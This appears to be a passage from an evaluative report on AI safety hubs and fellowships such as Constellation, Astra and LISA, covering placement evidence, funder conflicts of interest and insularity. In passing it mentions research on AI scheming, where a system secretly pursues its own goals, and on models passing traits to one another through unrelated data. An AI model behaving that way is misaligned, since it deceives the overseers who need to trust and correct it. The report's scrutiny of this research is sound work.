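The best way to estimate how often similar applicants get safety jobs without Astra would be to admit applicants near the cutoff at random, then follow those admitted and those turned away for a year or two, using the same definition of a safety job. Constellation could also compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, or with those who turned down an offer. Some of the comparison group would join MATS or another fellowship instead, which would help show funders choosing between programs what Astra adds to the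 alternatives. Detecting a difference between 80 and 60 percent with reasonable reliability takes about 80 people in each group, which is more than one cohort could supply, so Constellation would have to pool several years.

ARENA taught a course to 26 people at LISA in May and June 2026. By the end, six of them (23%) had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had secured those jobs before the course began. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which came about directly because the participants were at ARENA and LISA. Counting the six jobs as results of the course would therefore be misleading. The two hiring processes are a smaller result but better evidence of the course's effect.

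LASR Labs reports that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Its 13-week program pays a stipend of £11,000, far less than Astra's. LASR and Astra define placement differently, so their placement rates don't show that LASR is better. The rates do suggest that high placement is normal for selective programs, which makes it a poor way to choose between them.

The strongest case for Astra is the collaboration that led to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, where they began the scenario, and they later co-founded the AI Futures Project. Kairos and Constellation count *AI 2027* among the works that moved AI safety toward the mainstream. The three might still have met without Astra, since they shared a small specialty, but MATS was not an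 obvious substitute because it had no governance mentors that winter. If most of a fellowship's value comes from one or two such projects, its placement rate hardly matters. A funder would instead have to estimate how often a cohort produces one, which is hard to do from a single success.

Alex Mallen says that without Constellation's Visiting Fellowship he probably wouldn't have moved to Berkeley or got his current job at Redwood, at least within the following year. This is direct testimony about the fellowship's effect on him, but Constellation chose which former fellows to quote.

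LISA's list of achievements has the same weakness as Astra's placement rate. Besides the papers that came out within weeks of its opening, LISA says its residents helped develop six research agendas, including the use of sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a model. The agendas came through the MATS extension, so MATS's selection and mentoring deserve part of the credit. LISA also reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British AI Safety Institute hired some of its residents, but it doesn't give the number hired or the total number of residents.

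Tenants' accounts give somewhat better evidence. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight wrote that the MATS extension "would not have been possible without LISA" and that one scholar had taken a job with another member organization. Sleight also sat on LISA's advisory board, so this account isn't independent. ARENA's participants rated the value of being at LISA at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. Four complained that crowding made it hard to concentrate. The ratings show that participants liked being at LISA and found it useful, but there was no similar group in an ordinary office to compare them with.

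Constellation makes the bolder claim that some papers exist only because their authors met in its building. It features four papers, including *Subliminal Learning*, on how language models can pass traits to one another through seemingly unrelated data, but doesn't say which of the four, if any, began that way. The authors could easily say, and their answers would be better evidence of the building's effect than the placement rate.

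## Insularity and closeness to the funder

Critics of Constellation have complained that people in the office feel pressure to conform, that Open Philanthropy was too close to its grantees to judge them fairly, and that researchers who share buildings, friends and a funder consider too few ideas. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true without the others. For example, people could speak freely in an office even if its funder had serious conflicts of interest.

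### Pressure to conform

Most of the public evidence comes from Omega, an anonymous group that published a critique of Redwood Research at the end of March 2023, when Redwood still ran Constellation. Lightcone had closed its own Berkeley office that month. Its co-founder Oliver Habryka had also worried about status and exclusion.

Omega wrote that more than ten people, five of them Constellation members, had described pressure to conform or defer to others, for instance in lunch conversations. It also cited five to ten reports, two or three of them from members, from people who felt that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, in and outside the office. Some people said that the work culture or the lack of gender and racial diversity made them uncomfortable visiting.

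Omega talked to current and former Redwood staff and to people who had spent time in or around the office, and withheld details to protect them. It did not survey the members, so its counts don't show how common these experiences were. It corrected the passage several times in the first few days. It removed a complaint about unwelcome flirting after learning that the incident had happened elsewhere, and separated events at Constellation from what members had done in other places. The main writer later admitted that they should have checked some contributions more thoroughly.

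A commenter, Larks, objected that the original wording, about social pressure to "defer or act a certain way", was too broad to mean anything, since every workplace puts some pressure on people to behave in certain ways. Omega conceded that its criticism was "a bit fuzzy" and explained that people felt they had to behave as they thought funders and senior leaders wanted. Omega thought this pressure was stronger than at the Lightcone Offices or Open Philanthropy's own offices. This version of the criticism is more serious because it describes deference to people who control money and jobs, but Omega still gave no example of someone keeping an opinion quiet or dropping a project.

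A woman at ARC Evals, the team that became METR, said by contrast that she felt very comfortable at Constellation and had never felt that she needed to defer or that people valued her for her dating potential. She also opposed pressure to balance the numbers of men and women. In her experience, when offices do this by hiring women for non-technical jobs, people assume that every woman there is non-technical. She said that she was socially close to Redwood, holds her ground easily, and can be oblivious to things that bother others. ARC Evals had used the office while the team was getting started, and had found three employees and two people on work trials through Redwood's training and recruitment programs. Her account and Omega's could both be accurate, since the office may suit confident, well-connected people better than newcomers.

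Omega's anonymity makes its evidence harder to assess. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a forum post replying to Omega, asked the group to disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The request was reasonable because an author competing for Open Philanthropy's money would have a motive to criticize Redwood. But people who depend on that money also have reason to stay anonymous. Someone at Open Philanthropy wrote that the funder tries not to penalize applicants for disagreeing with it, but sympathized with people who feel vulnerable because only one funder supports their kind of work.

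An anonymous survey of everyone who uses the office would be much better evidence than either side's anecdotes, especially if another hub asked the same questions. In 2023, a staff member who helped run Constellation said it already had an anonymous feedback form for members but had not set one up for outsiders.

### The funder in the building

Open Philanthropy disclosed in its June 2023 announcement that it had staff working from Constellation. Omega had reported this tie that spring, along with others. Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for use of the space, and one of its co-chief executives sat on Redwood's four-person board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with a different grantmaker.

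An independent source partly supports this list. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the researcher Paul Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. This is presumably the same marriage as the one on the list, since Omega had named Christiano as a Redwood board member.

One reader of the critique asked whether the relationships overlapped with the grants, and whether those grantmakers could influence the grants. Omega had not said. Open Philanthropy's announcements don't show whether anyone stepped aside from a decision. Even the disclosure about the shared office is missing from its *Constellation General Support*, which covers the $3.2 million grant, and from the three sentences on the $16.75 million.

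The critique also helps fill a gap in the grant record. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $20 million in two grants, in 2021 and 2022, and about a third of it was for running Constellation. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, gave the same share in a comment. Adding that third, roughly $6.7 million, would raise Open Philanthropy's total for Constellation from $22.95 million to nearly $30 million. If Open Philanthropy kept paying for its own desks at Constellation after Constellation became a separate charity, some of the fees Constellation earned in 2023 also came from Open Philanthropy.

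Constellation still depends heavily on the same funder. Constellation's *Director of Business Operations*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, puts the annual budget at about $20 million and names Coefficient Giving as the only funder. At that rate, the $16.75 million award would last about ten months. Coefficient Giving has therefore probably made further large awards, unless other donors cover much of the budget.

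The formal ties look weaker than they did at Redwood. The advertisement lists four directors: Thomas and James Bregan, who co-founded Constellation; Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI; and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. It doesn't list any of them as working for the funder. But Evans is also an Astra mentor, so he helps govern an organization whose fellows work with him. Constellation says its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, used to work at Coefficient Giving.

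The funder's staff are more visible in Astra. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors that Constellation lists for 2026, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, while the next-largest group, from the Safe AI Forum, has five. The 13 include Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's GCR Capacity Building team for more than five years, according to Open Philanthropy, and Max Daniel, who recommended ending the funding for Wytham Abbey. Another is Jake Mendel, who came to the funder from Apollo Research, one of LISA's tenants (Open Philanthropy, *Jake Mendel*).

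Fellows can learn a lot from these mentors about which projects a major funder thinks are missing, and Coefficient Giving gets a close look at people it may want to hire or support. But a fellow who argues that Coefficient Giving's strategy is mistaken might be doing so under a mentor who works there, in a program it pays for, shortly before needing a grant. The arrangement also complicates Coefficient Giving's evaluation of Astra, because its grantmakers would be judging a program in which their colleagues do much of the teaching.

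People also move in the other direction. Eli Rose led the Capacity Building team and oversaw its grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Eli Rose*. He has since left and is starting an AI strategy research organization with a Constellation resident, according to MATS's *Benjamin Chang*. There is no sign that his plans affected any grant, and such moves are normal in a small field. But grantmakers may later want to work with the people they assess, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms.

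The best defense of this closeness is that it gives the funder better information. A grantmaker who has lunch with researchers hears about failed experiments that never reach a report and learns whose judgment other people trust. This matters more in AI safety than in vaccination because the results are harder to measure. One commenter defended the funder's seat on Redwood's board in a similar way, noting that funders commonly take board seats and that many people blamed FTX's investors for not having done so after it collapsed.

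Grantmakers have more of that information about some groups than others, though. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded some academics he considered obvious choices, and he suspected a bias against academia. The grantmaker who handled much of this work replied that nobody had rejected them, but that applications from groups that had lost FTX money had left no time to contact them. Even without favoritism, this shows how an office could affect grants, because grantmakers who are short of time can assess a group down the hall more easily than a professor they have never met.

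Funders can also rely on private information instead of public evidence. Omega argued that Redwood had little incentive to publish for funders, because Open Philanthropy already knew its plans through the board and the office. Other donors and researchers did not have this access. The very short grant announcements make the lack of public evidence worse.

Another anonymous critic objected to the $1.8 million that Open Philanthropy gave in December 2022 to the Atlas Fellowship, a talent program based at Constellation, a month after pausing most new longtermist commitments. But the pause allowed exceptions, and sharing an office does not by itself show that this one was undeserved.

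LISA's board, chaired by a barrister, seems somewhat more independent of the field, although Adam Gleave and Ryan Kidd are AI safety insiders. The Charity Commission register now lists six trustees, including Connor Campbell, who joined in April 2026. It doesn't give their employers, so it doesn't show whether any of them have ties to Coefficient Giving.

A good board solves only part of the problem, because a hub that needs one donor to renew its grants has to care what that donor thinks. Donations through Coefficient Giving's new funds would not change this much, because the same staff would still choose the grants. Money from a funder with its own grantmakers would help more. Coefficient Giving could also exclude anyone who mentors at Constellation, or has close personal ties there, from decisions about it, and ask an outside reviewer to assess the largest grants.

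### The range of ideas

Transformer argues that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, they can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas come to dominate the field. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder. The funder evidently tolerates some criticism from its grantees, but a writer whose publication it funds also has a reason to go easy on it.

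The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behavior. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed the surge to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers keep reinventing existing methods because they ignore mainstream academic venues. Transformer also quotes researchers who compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the overinterpreted ape-language experiments of fifty years ago. They worried that a small, overlapping set of authors, already convinced of the danger, would read too much into ambiguous behavior.

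These examples give good reason to worry about the field, but less reason to worry about shared offices. The people in them also share funders, training programs and online forums, any of which could spread an idea without a shared office. Google DeepMind was also pulling back from some of its interpretability work the week the article appeared, so a popular research area can still lose support.

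Redwood's first large project is a more direct example because Redwood ran the hub. The team repeatedly trained a language system on examples designed to defeat it, hoping it would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. The system fell well short of that goal. Omega called the failure unsurprising because hundreds of researchers had failed at similar defenses over almost a decade, and thought a thorough literature review and advice from specialists would have saved considerable time and money.

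Steinhardt disagreed, replying that any ambitious project looks obviously doomed once it has failed, and that people had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected them to fail. This is a strong reply to the claim that Redwood should have known better. It is weaker against Omega's narrower point that Redwood could have consulted more specialists first, which would have taken little effort even if the team had then gone ahead. Steinhardt's role as an adviser also shows that Redwood was not completely closed to academia.

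Sam Marks of Anthropic says that talking to researchers at Constellation was "an essential part" of how he formed his views on the threats from AI and on which safety research to prioritize. Constellation uses this as a recommendation, and it may well be one. But people would say the same thing whether they had heard better arguments or absorbed the views of those around them. Catalini found that labs in the same building came to cite more similar literature, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss.

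Visitors disagreed about how open conversation at Constellation is in an online discussion of where to do the kind of speculative work associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One said they felt less drawn to open-ended discussion at Constellation, and thought this was largely because people's jobs shaped the culture. Another said Constellation might be the best place in the world to get good answers about how aliens might build advanced AI. If jobs are the cause, a funder could do more to encourage open-ended discussion by paying some people to explore than by changing who sits where.

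Insularity also saves time. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Such delays matter to people who think dangerous AI may arrive within a few years. Peer review is also not always worth the wait, since some overworked reviewers in computer science now have ChatGPT do their reviews.

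But researchers can get outside criticism quickly, for example by sending a draft to a skeptical specialist. Getting them to want it is harder. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why safety researchers outside academia don't publish in traditional venues. One common reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. A successful hub would lead more researchers to say this.

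Both hubs make some effort to reach outsiders. Constellation's Senior Briefings Program brings in senior decision-makers to learn about risks from AI, and the person who runs it spent more than a decade in civil rights litigation and policy, according to Constellation. In November 2025 Constellation held a day of technical talks and questions for industry professionals. It also hosts weekly seminars with guest speakers, and one of its event managers founded The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about the future of AI.

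The briefings and the industry workshop mostly let outsiders learn from safety researchers, which may spread the field's ideas without testing them. The seminars could do more to test those ideas, depending on how often Constellation invites people who think its researchers are wrong.

LISA's charitable objects, as the Charity Commission records them, include "wide-ranging and interdisciplinary" research and contributing to public debate in "a broad and diverse way". That fits its stated wish to support many research agendas, but its admission rules work against variety by giving weight to shared mission and references. A hub can support many technical agendas and still have nobody in the office who doubts the assumptions those agendas share.

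### AI companies' fellowships

Constellation also collaborates with two AI companies on fellowships they run, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. Three of Astra's 11 empirical mentors, one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, take part through these programs.

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship, a pilot for outside researchers that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors, and can work at Constellation or remotely. By the end they must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems.

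Company mentors appeal to researchers because they know which safety problems come up in practice, and may be able to get a good method adopted or help a fellow find a job. One of Constellation's stated aims is also to speed up the use of safety research inside AI companies. Omega thought that Redwood already relied on personal relationships at Constellation to influence those companies, and doubted that this would be enough. It argued that even senior employees cannot always change a company's strategy, citing the OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic.

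The fellowships may also make researchers less willing to criticize the companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether fellows, who are not employees, face the same review. Even without one, a fellow who hopes for a job at OpenAI might avoid projects that could make the company look bad.

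Constellation could make the arrangement easier to judge by publishing what the companies pay it, who chooses the fellows' topics and whether a company can delay or block a paper. Company money would make Constellation less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but many of its researchers study the dangers of those companies' systems.
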